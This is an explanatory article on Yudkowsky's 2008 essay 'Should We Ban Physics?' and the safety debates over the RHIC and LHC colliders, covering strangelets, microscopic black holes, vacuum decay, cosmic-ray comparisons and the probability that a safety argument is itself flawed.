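# Yudkowsky's "Should We Ban Physics?" and the tiny risks of particle accelerators

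## The 2008 post and the collider fears behind it

*Should We Ban Physics?* is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 21 July 2008. In it, Yudkowsky asked whether an intelligent species would do better to ban experiments that physicists have calculated to be safe but cannot guarantee are safe, since any calculation may contain a mistake. He wrote it in response to an argument about a collider, a machine that accelerates particles and makes them collide. Some people feared that the collider might destroy the Earth.

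The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* explains that RHIC's physicists hoped to recreate the "soup" of quarks and gluons that existed just after the big bang, before those particles bound together into protons and neutrons. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, mostly collides protons, at much higher energies. CERN built it to look for new particles, especially the Higgs boson, and first sent a beam around the full ring on 10 September 2008, seven weeks after Yudkowsky's post.

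People feared three disasters. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary atoms. Under certain assumptions, it might convert the matter around it into more of itself. According to standard theory, a microscopic black hole should evaporate at once, but a stable one might sink into the planet and swallow it. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Brookhaven's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) described it as a transition to "a new, more stable universe".

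### The letters of 1999

In March 1999 Scientific American ran "A Little Big Bang", an article about RHIC by Madhusree Mukerjee. According to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*, worried readers inundated the magazine with mail. Gordon Smith's post to a physics mailing list, *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999), reproduces what the July issue printed. Michael Cogill, of Coquitlam, British Columbia, feared that physicists might "alter the underlying nature of things" beyond repair. Walter Wagner asked about black holes. He calculated that RHIC fell short of the energy needed to make one, but added that "my calculations might be wrong" and that the only way to find the threshold was to build a collider and run it. Yudkowsky took up the worry in Wagner's remark nine years later.

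Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, replied in the same issue. He took the general question seriously, recalling that Enrico Fermi and others on the Manhattan Project had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He offered reassurance about RHIC on the grounds that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) already cause higher-energy collisions in the atmosphere, and that physicists had explored neighbouring conditions well enough to trust their theory. He dismissed black holes as not credible, but raised a danger that neither letter had mentioned. Strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", he wrote, and one might worry about an "ice-9" transition, an allusion to the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. He considered this doomsday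 implausible too, since strangelets would start out very small and would not be "aggressive".

Advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used in that reply to rule out black holes at present-day accelerators, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). This does not mean that such black holes would be dangerous. But a safety argument, meaning the whole chain of theory, model and calculation used to conclude that an experiment is safe, had been made by a physicist who would later win a Nobel Prize and had still lost one of its premises within a few years.

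The press took up the concern about strangelets. On 18 July the Sunday Times of London reported, under the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", that Brookhaven had set up a committee to investigate. The next day Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, said in a press release that responsible scientists had examined the matter and found "no chance" of disaster. Jonathan Leake, who wrote the story, told Physics World that the laboratory had mishandled its response and was itself to blame for the outcry.

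Marburger's committee consisted of Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, whom Johnson's earlier legal history, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), calls "the inadvertent rabble-rouser". They finished by the end of September. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (the RHIC Review) dealt mostly with strangelets and estimated the probability of a single dangerous event over the machine's life, which they took to be about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years. They judged all three disasters "firmly excluded" and saw no reason to delay the start. Brookhaven had a stake in that answer because CERN was a competitor and, as Johnson points out, could have benefited from a delay at RHIC.

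### LA-602 and the RHIC Review

In *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, posted on 19 June 2008, Yudkowsky compared the committee's report with a much older one. He considered the older report genuine inquiry and the committee's "a work of public relations."

In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote LA-602, a then-classified Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing enough energy to heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. For the burning to spread, each newly heated region has to produce energy faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which radiate energy as they swerve past nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. Where the three physicists lacked data, they deliberately made the most dangerous assumption. They still found that losses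 exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, which they found disquieting, but only bombs far bigger than any then under consideration could have heated enough air to matter. In a fireball that large, light scattering off hot electrons would remove even more energy.

Near the end, they qualified their reassurance by allowing that "some other less simple mode of burning" might maintain itself in the atmosphere. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

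Yudkowsky quoted that caveat as a "distinct possibility". The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, quotes it as a "distant probability", and the surviving scan, though poor, also has "distant". The difference matters a little, because "distinct" makes the danger sound more serious. Kent also recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck he would have called off the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had turned out to be greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602 provides no basis for one, since it compares energy gained with energy lost.

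Yudkowsky contrasted this with the RHIC Review, which opens with a six-page summary for the general reader and leaves the physics to eighteen pages of appendices. He thought its assumptions looked about as firm as those in LA-602, but he objected to how it reached its answer, because everyone knew what the report would conclude before anyone wrote it. He proposed that authors write such reports as though someone would shoot a hostage for any error, whether or not it changed the conclusion, because only then would they stay curious about every step.

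Decent evidence supports the charge. Marburger had announced "no chance" more than two months before the committee finished. Robert Park (1999) corrected the Sunday Times in his newsletter *What's New*, writing that Marburger had asked the physicists for a white paper "explaining why it's not a worry". In 2002, Jaffe told Shameer Shah, an MIT student interviewing him for a bachelor's thesis, that no scientist who understood the physics had seen the slightest threat. Jaffe also said Wilczek had joined the committee "to pay the wages of his sin".

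The other half of the contrast is weaker. Yudkowsky praised LA-602 for not opening with its conclusion, but the first sentence of its abstract states that a self-propagating reaction is unlikely. The report is also dated thirteen months after the first nuclear test, so it could not have reassured the physicists at that test. One commenter offered a simpler explanation for the difference in tone: the bomb-makers could admit a remaining risk because a military project would get its money anyway.

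Yudkowsky wrote that he did not feel "the smallest particle of real fear" about colliders. He found the basic comparison with cosmic rays fairly convincing and preferred to save his concern for large dangers that nobody can calculate. He was bothered that physicists were getting into the habit of treating a question about human extinction as a matter of calming the public. He mostly excused the committee, because he thought that anyone who admits a trace of danger puts the funding of a whole field at risk. The only way to get an honest assessment, he concluded, is to classify it for fifty years. The computer scientist Hal Finney objected in the comments that society can't decide which risks to take if the report is secret. Yudkowsky agreed and said he did not know how to solve the general problem.

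### The Oxford conference and the post

A month later, Yudkowsky met the opposite attitude at a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. It ran from 17 to 20 July 2008 at the Saïd Business School, and he was on the programme twice. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists the dangers it covered, which ranged from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to asteroids and nanotechnology. Somebody there argued that the LHC's safety papers might be wrong, and *Should We Ban Physics?* appeared the day after the conference closed.

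"Should We Ban Physics?" begins with Marie Curie, who died of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, after years of exposure to the radioactive substances she had learned to isolate. Yudkowsky writes that she could not have known the danger, and that only a fear of anything new could have saved her. But radiation therapy has since saved many cancer patients, far outnumbering the one physicist who died. A ban would have prevented all of physics, not just that line of research, and with it the Industrial Revolution. The species survives even though some people die along the way. He also repeats his father's joke that if someone invented the car today, the saddle industry would arrange to have it outlawed.

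This reckoning works only because the harm was limited to Curie. Yudkowsky then supposes that the laws of physics had been different, and that her purified radium had set off something like a runaway chain reaction that ignited the atmosphere or produced a strangelet. She would have had no more warning than she actually had, and there would have been no later patients to weigh against the loss.

At the conference, someone had proposed a policy that, Yudkowsky argued, "amounted to a ban on all physics experiments" that produce novel physical situations. People could still measure what already exists, for example by weighing a rock, but they could not purify radium. They could not even X-ray the rock without first showing that X-rays of exactly the same kind constantly strike rocks in nature. The policy would also rule out the LHC, because its collisions match those of cosmic rays in energy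 but are not exactly the same. Yudkowsky based this reading on the proposal's premise that anyone who does something new and calculates that it is safe may have miscalculated. If that possibility is reason enough to stop the LHC, he could see no reason to stop only the LHC.

Yudkowsky reports that the proposer denied the policy amounted to a blanket ban, but he does not go further into the proposer's argument because the two were still discussing it. The post therefore gives the novelty rule as Yudkowsky derived it and does not quote the original proposal.

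The post also does not name them or give any probabilities. The most likely source is a talk by Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, scheduled for the Sunday, the last day of the conference, but this is inferred from other documents. Two days after the post, in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky described a conference speaker, again unnamed, who thought the LHC should not be turned on. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory, model or calculations in the LHC paper were wrong and, if they were, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine would destroy the world. The conference abstract by Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, identifies the same three places where a safety argument can fail and uses the LHC as its test case. Oxford's recording of the lecture, put online in 2009, lists Ord as the speaker, and Ord, Hillerbrand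 and Sandberg (2008) submitted a paper with the same title on 30 October.

Ord had been making a version of the point since the spring. In his blog entry *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (15 April 2008), Sandberg reports Ord's argument that risk estimates for the LHC assume the known physics that the machine was built to test. Sandberg also describes the stricter view of the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, that no result could justify an avoidable risk of destroying all present and future goodness.

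If the identification is right, the denial makes sense. The abstract is about how far to trust an estimate and does not call for experiments to stop. According to Yudkowsky's follow-up, the conference authors were apparently content to see the LHC switched on after a bit more analysis, which is far from banning physics. He thought that position disingenuous, since no further paper could remove the chance of a mistake in the analysis.

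Yudkowsky set the proposer's argument aside and looked for the strongest case for the novelty rule itself. He left out the politics, which he thought hopeless, and asked, without answering, whether more species across all possible universes, with all possible laws of physics, survive in the long term by keeping to the rule until they can think without error or by going ahead with their experiments.

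## What comparison with cosmic rays shows about collider safety

CERN's physicists knew that the LHC's collisions differ from those of cosmic rays. They start their safety argument by comparing energies, which in cosmic-ray collisions have exceeded the LHC's many times over, and then have to account for the other differences.

### Counting the impacts

CERN designed the LHC to collide protons head-on, each with 7 TeV of energy, so that 14 TeV is available for making new particles. (A TeV is a trillion electronvolts, about a thousand times the energy contained in a proton's mass.) When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, which leaves far less for making new particles. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at √s≥14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (Taylor, 2008) gives the energy E that a ray needs to match the LHC as 2EM = (14 TeV)², where M is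 the energy in the stationary proton's mass. Since M is about 0.00094 TeV, E is about 100,000 TeV, or 10¹⁷ electronvolts (eV). The most energetic cosmic rays on record reach about 10²⁰ eV.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), written for CERN, estimates how many comparable collisions cosmic rays have already caused. About 5×10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least 10¹⁷ eV hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface measures about 5×10¹⁸ square centimetres, so the whole planet receives about 250,000 such impacts a second, or more than 3×10²² over 4.5 billion years (1.4×10¹⁷ seconds). CERN expected the LHC to produce a billion collisions a second in each of its two main detectors for about ten million seconds a year, or about 10¹⁷ collisions per detector over its planned life. On these figures, the Earth has already undergone the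 equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has undergone the equivalent of a billion, and the stars of the visible universe together about 10³¹.

Taylor's independent count gives 600,000 programmes for the Earth and 7 billion for the Sun. A factor of a few hardly matters here. The composition of the rays could matter more, because an iron nucleus spreads its energy over 56 protons and neutrons, so each hits with only a small share. Giddings and Mangano (2008) allowed for this in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*. If every ray were iron, their estimate for the Earth would fall from about 10²² collisions to about 2×10²⁰, still more than a thousand times the LHC's total.

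### Fast products and slow ones

For vacuum decay, the comparison requires little more than that cosmic-ray collisions match the collider's in energy. A bubble of lower-energy space would spread whether or not the particles that started it were moving, and Ellis and colleagues argue that if colliders could start such bubbles, cosmic rays would have done so billions of years ago. A black hole or a strangelet, however, would have to stay in the Earth to do any harm.

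When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, the products carry the ray's forward momentum. A heavy particle made this way would move at almost the speed of light and, if nothing stopped it, would cross the Earth in about four hundredths of a second. The LHC's two beams carry equal and opposite momentum, so some of its products could emerge slowly. Anything slower than 11 kilometres a second, the Earth's escape velocity, would be held by the Earth's gravity. Giddings and Mangano expected most black holes from the LHC to move faster than that, but assumed, to be cautious, that some would be slower. Ellis and colleagues accept that the two situations are "not directly comparable".

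Electric charge closes much of the gap, because a charged particle loses energy to the matter it crosses, whatever the particle is made of. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop a singly charged black hole with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop one well above 100 TeV. (Physicists give particle masses in units of energy.) If charged black holes were stable and dangerous, the Sun should therefore have collected many of them. This argument doesn't cover strangelets, which might shatter instead of stopping, or black holes with no charge.

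### Strangelets and supernovae

Physicists mainly feared a strangelet with negative charge, because it would attract atomic nuclei and could absorb them one after another. A positive one would gather electrons and settle in the nearest solid as an unusual kind of atom. In theory, positive charge is more likely, but Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, did not rely on this. They assumed that stable negative strangelets exist and that collisions produce them only at very low speeds relative to the colliding pair as a whole. They reasoned that a strangelet holds together about as firmly as an ordinary nucleus and should survive impacts below roughly a tenth of the speed of light. One made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving much faster and would almost certainly break up, so the Moon's survival would be no evidence about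 the safety of RHIC.

Dar and colleagues needed a natural equivalent of a collider, and found one in the rare cases where two cosmic rays collide nearly head-on with nearly equal energies. A strangelet from such a collision would move slowly, come to rest in the thin gas between the stars within a few million years, and end up in a star that formed later. Using the flux of lead nuclei among cosmic rays, accumulated over ten billion years, they calculated that a star like the Sun would contain on average 10¹⁶ × p strangelets, where p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. A single strangelet could turn the star into strange matter, in an explosion at least as conspicuous as a supernova.

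A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae every thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed a completely new kind of supernova that occurred half as often as the known ones, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC was to make about 2×10¹⁰ gold collisions a year, which puts the yearly risk below 2×10⁻⁹, or one in 500 million. If the stars burned up slowly instead of exploding, the extra starlight would give the same limit. Under the paper's most pessimistic assumptions about slow burning, the limit is a hundred times weaker.

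The method gives a much weaker limit for lead collisions at the LHC. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets appear only at or above the collider's own energy, and fewer lead nuclei in space reach the LHC's energy. This shrinks the margin by a factor of about 50,000, so the method can only show that the risk is below about one in ten thousand a year. They recommended finding a better argument before the LHC ran. If collisions between iron nuclei, which are far more common in space, make strangelets as readily as collisions between lead nuclei, the margin grows by a factor of 100 billion.

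Ellis and colleagues argued instead from RHIC's measurements. Its collisions produce particles in the proportions expected at a temperature of 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet should melt at a small fraction of that temperature, and they compare making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Strangelets also need a surplus of matter over antimatter, which shrinks as the collision energy rises. For both reasons, the LHC is less likely than RHIC to produce them. This is a good argument, but it relies on an understanding of heavy-ion collisions, which Dar and colleagues had tried to do without.

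Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate against the limits drawn from the Moon and from supernovae. The supernova limit depends on the cube of the speed at which strangelets break up, so it is a thousand times weaker if they break up at a hundredth of the speed of light rather than a tenth. Strangelets might also be unstable, with a lifetime between a millionth of a second and a million years, long enough to wreck the Earth but too short for them to reach a new star. They might become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, the main material in space, yet grow when they absorb the heavier nuclei found on Earth. Or the recoil from absorbing hydrogen might speed them up again until they broke apart.

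The RHIC Review's limits from the Moon had a different weakness. They depended on iron, which is plentiful there, being a fair stand-in for gold. Kent pointed out that the Moon gives no useful limit if only the heaviest nuclei make strangelets. The comparison gained some support when RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. Ellis and colleagues report that the same furnace model describes the results for copper and gold. Kent also suggested that even positive strangelets, supposedly harmless, might become dangerous if someone reused contaminated detector parts in a spacecraft bound for the Sun, where the pressure could force strangelet and nuclei together.

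None of this is evidence that dangerous strangelets exist. Kent objected to the risk figures and did not challenge the theoretical case against such strangelets. To believe a limit of two in a billion, one has to be about that sure of every assumption behind it, a problem that Ord and colleagues later expressed as a formula. It would be hard to be that sure of a break-up speed taken from ordinary nuclei.

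### Black holes and dead stars

Giddings and Mangano's case against dangerous black holes has three layers, and each takes over if the one before it fails.

Under Einstein's theory of gravity in ordinary space, the LHC could not make black holes. It could make them only if space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, in which gravity becomes strong at short range. Such holes should evaporate through Hawking radiation, the particles that quantum theory predicts any black hole will give off. No experiment has yet been sensitive enough to detect this radiation from a black hole, but a more general rule of quantum mechanics also implies that the holes should decay. Anything that quarks can combine to make can also decay back into lighter particles unless a conservation law prevents it, and none does here. The holes' expected lifetime is around 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

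Suppose the black holes are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. The Sun's survival is already evidence against stable charged holes, so dangerous ones would have to lose their charge. The known way to do so is the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles and one of each pair cancels some of the hole's charge. This mechanism rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so those principles would have to hold when the hole loses its charge but fail when it should evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens. They did not call it impossible, because the Schwinger mechanism works outside the hole's horizon, while Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself.

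So they assumed the black holes would be stable and neutral, and calculated how fast they would grow. The answer depends mostly on the crossover radius, the distance beyond which extra dimensions no longer strengthen gravity. Once a hole draws in matter from beyond that distance, it pulls with only ordinary gravity, which is very weak because the hole's mass is tiny. If the crossover radius is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom), a hole in the Earth would not grow significantly before the Sun dies. With a larger radius, it might consume the planet much sooner.

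A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop neutral black holes that would pass through the Earth or the Sun. Giddings and Mangano estimate that a hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times as fast as it would consume the Earth. For any crossover radius above about 15 ångströms, such holes should have destroyed white dwarfs within millions of years. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, including heavy ones with magnetic fields too weak to keep the cosmic rays out.

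The two limits therefore overlap. Below 200 ångströms the Earth is safe because growth is too slow, and above 15 ångströms the holes cannot exist because the white dwarfs do. Every possible radius falls under at least one of these arguments, and anything between 15 and 200 falls under both. The calculation also errs on the side of caution, taking the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star. The results vary with the number of dimensions, counting time as one:

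| Dimensions | Shortest growth time in the Earth | Fate of dense stars if such holes existed |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with the largest crossover radius allowed | About 300,000 years | White dwarfs gone within a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs gone within a few thousand years |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Heavy white dwarfs gone within 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars gone within about 10 million years |

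The last row is based on neutron stars because white dwarfs, which are less dense, could not stop the heaviest black holes in eight or more dimensions. Neutron stars' magnetic fields keep most cosmic rays away, so Giddings and Mangano had to rely on black holes made in a companion star or by neutrinos, which have no charge. They had less confidence in these limits, but this matters little because in those cases the Earth would outlast the Sun anyway.

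### The bias of survivors

Ellis and colleagues count the cosmic-ray impacts on the Earth and add that "the planet still exists". This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because of an observation selection effect. Nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth, so people would find their planet intact however common disasters were. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that our existence does not even rule out a universe where a typical neighbourhood is wiped out every 10,000 years and we have merely been lucky. The Moon's survival is doubtful evidence too, because its collapse would probably release enough radiation to end life on Earth, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*.

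Tegmark and Bostrom looked for objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice it. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars and dim their light, which a collapsed planet would be too small to do. Many stars are more than ten billion years old. White dwarfs and distant supernovae have the same advantage as evidence, since the loss of a faraway star would not harm us.

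Vacuum decay spreads at the speed of light, so nobody can see it coming, and Tegmark and Bostrom used another method, based on when the Earth formed. Suppose that decay destroys any region of space at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that a region lasts for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). They multiplied this probability by an existing simulation-based estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each stage of the universe's history. If τ is short, nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early, before much of space had been destroyed. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would then be surprisingly late. For τ = 2.5 billion years, only 5 per cent of observers would live on a planet that formed that late or later. The share falls to 1 per cent for τ = 1.6 billion years and to 0.1 per cent for τ = 1.1 billion years.

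They concluded that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The RHIC Review suggested that natural events would cause them at least a thousand times as often as a collider would, so they put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected to both steps. If a danger threatens only planets that already exist, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving any given stretch of time, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how large the risk is. The argument works only for something that would also have destroyed the region before the planet formed. Vacuum decay would have, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which thanks Kent for spotting loopholes, uses the formation date mainly for that case. Kent's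 second objection changes the final figure more. On the RHIC Review's most cautious assumptions, natural collisions outnumber the collider's by a factor of ten, not a thousand, which raises the limit on the risk to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He also disputed that even one in a trillion is "reassuringly small" when the loss would include all future generations.

### A collider seven times as powerful

The safety arguments for the LHC don't automatically apply to a larger machine. CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could eventually reach 100 TeV. A cosmic ray needs about 5×10¹⁸ eV to match that. By Taylor's fit to the data, such rays are nearly four thousand times rarer than those that match the LHC.

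Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated Giddings and Mangano's analysis at this energy. They concentrated on six dimensions. With more than six, a black hole would take longer than the solar system's lifetime to consume the Earth, and with five, the danger requires very finely adjusted assumptions. They could exclude stable charged black holes because white dwarfs would have stopped them in large numbers.

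Neutral black holes were harder to rule out. The result depends on the Planck mass, which in these theories sets the energy at which gravity becomes strong. If the Planck mass is below 7.3 TeV, a white dwarf should have caught at least one neutral black hole in a billion years, which would have destroyed the star. Above 7.3 TeV, black holes made by cosmic rays would be heavy and fast enough to pass through a white dwarf, so its survival is no longer evidence of safety. The collider could still make neutral black holes at Planck masses up to about 14 TeV, and Sokolov and Pshirkov call this remaining range "some loophole".

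The astronomical evidence for this case, unlike the LHC's, was incomplete, though the gap was narrow. It matters only if Hawking radiation does not occur, the black holes still lose their charge, and the Planck mass lies in the right range. Even then, only a tiny fraction of the black holes would be slow enough to stay in the Earth, and those would need at least hundreds of thousands of years to consume it. Better data on high-energy neutrinos or the composition of cosmic rays could close the gap, as could the discovery of old neutron stars near the centre of the galaxy.

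### Eighteen years of running

CERN shut the LHC down at the end of June 2026, after nearly 18 years, to rebuild it. Boyle (2026), in *World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade*, reports that its successor, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in 2030 with up to ten times the luminosity, meaning many more collisions in the same time. The cosmic-ray argument still holds at that higher collision rate. In 2008, Taylor allowed for a tenfold upgrade and still found that the Earth had taken 60,000 times as many comparable impacts from cosmic rays.

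Those 18 years add very little evidence of safety. If a collision had destroyed the Earth quickly, nobody would be here to record it, so the selection effect applies in full. Even if we ignore that effect, 18 years without a disaster rule out only a yearly risk above about 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A slowly growing black hole would not be noticeable yet either.

The measurements taken in those years are better evidence, because the results could have been different and people would still have been alive to see them. Searches at RHIC had found no strangelets by 2008. By 2016, LHC searches for the effects of extra dimensions had raised the lower limit on the Planck mass to 3.5 TeV in the models Sokolov and Pshirkov considered. Giddings and Mangano use a cautious rule that a black hole needs at least three times the Planck mass. Making one would then take at least 10.5 of the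 LHC's 14 TeV, plus any energy lost in the collision.

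## How the chance of a flawed argument changes a tiny risk figure

Michelangelo Mangano, who with Steven Giddings had used white dwarfs to argue that the LHC was safe, also spoke at the Oxford conference in July 2008. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he mentioned probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, although physicists have never published odds for a black-hole disaster. A risk that small is not worth worrying about if his argument is right, but the figure leaves out the far greater chance that a physicist has made a mistake somewhere.

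Ord had complained about such figures that April in the Uehiro Centre's *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*. People were hearing that the LHC had a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth with a strangelet. He replied that a physicist of the 1880s who trusted Newton would have seen no chance that an experiment could curve space, and would have ruled out lasers too. Today's physicists already know that their theories are incomplete, because relativity and quantum mechanics don't fit together. Ord concluded that the true risk must be "much higher" than the stated one, though he thought nobody could calculate it precisely.

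### Adding the chance of error

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Its readers want to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe all told. Ord and colleagues connect the two with a standard rule of probability, in which ¬ means "not":

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

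The total chance of catastrophe is P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A), where X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound. The first product is the reported risk, P(X|A), scaled down a little because the argument might be flawed. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, and the safety report omits it.

Suppose a report gives the risk of catastrophe as one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. The reader also thinks that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The risk is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻⁹, from the case where the argument is sound, plus 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶, from the case where it is flawed. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all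 of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would therefore be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small and the stakes are very high. An extra 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent but hardly changes a risk of 10 per cent, and an extra one in a million chance of a house fire is not worth worrying about. An assurance of "no chance", like Marburger's in 1999, sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the second product unchanged. The 2025 paper *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a similar trade-off for AI systems, where belief in a system's safety depends on both the claim and confidence in the argument for it. A developer who claims that a system poses no cyber-risk at all may have to accept less confidence in the argument.

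Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake could just as easily make most estimates too high as too low, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, where he compares an election model with a lottery. The model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and nobody has any other information. If the model has a bug, its users fall back on what they would have believed without it, which is about 50 per cent. In the lottery, Bob is one of a billion players. Someone may have misunderstood how the lottery works, but that is no reason to think it favours Bob, so his chance stays at one in a billion. A tiny probability therefore needs correcting when an argument has pushed it far below what people would have believed without that argument.

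### Three places to go wrong

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into its theory (T), its model (M) and its calculations (C). A theory is general, like Newton's account of gravity. A model applies it to a particular case, such as an asteroid with a certain position and speed, and the calculations then produce a number. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

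where P(M|T) is the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is. They treat errors of calculation as independent of the other two. A theory or model only has to be "adequate", meaning accurate enough for the question. This improves on Ord's April post, because a theory that physicists know to be incomplete may still be perfectly good for judging a collider.

Lord Kelvin relied on a flawed theory when he estimated the age of the Earth from the rate at which it loses heat. He got 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of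 software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo is the most worrying of these for collider safety because its designers knew the stakes and worked at Los Alamos, where physicists had written LA-602 eight years earlier.

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions follow honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations. Because physicists are better at arithmetic and have more time, Ord and colleagues consider one mistake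 in a thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

These rates come from medicine, and physicists may do better, as Ord and colleagues concede. The LHC papers had also received far more scrutiny than an ordinary article. But a long argument has many places where an error can occur. The supernova argument of Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps to reach its limit of two in a billion a year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Even the chance of an error in a single step is 50,000 times the two-in-a-billion figure. Not every error would overturn the conclusion, so 0.3 per cent is better read as an upper limit on the chance of a serious flaw at that error rate.

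### The bound for the LHC

To apply the formula to the LHC, Ord and colleagues work backwards from the number of deaths people might accept. Destroying the Earth would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, so a probability P(X) of doing it means 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) expected deaths. Suppose society will tolerate at most 1,000. Then P(X) can't exceed 1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Since the flawed-argument term is only part of P(X), it must be below that too:

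P(X|¬A) P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

They thought it would be bold to put the chance of a flaw much below one in a thousand, but for the sake of argument they allowed one in ten thousand. P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, must then be below 0.15 per cent, or below 0.015 per cent if the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. Their earlier example, which set both probabilities at one in a thousand, would give 6,500 expected deaths.

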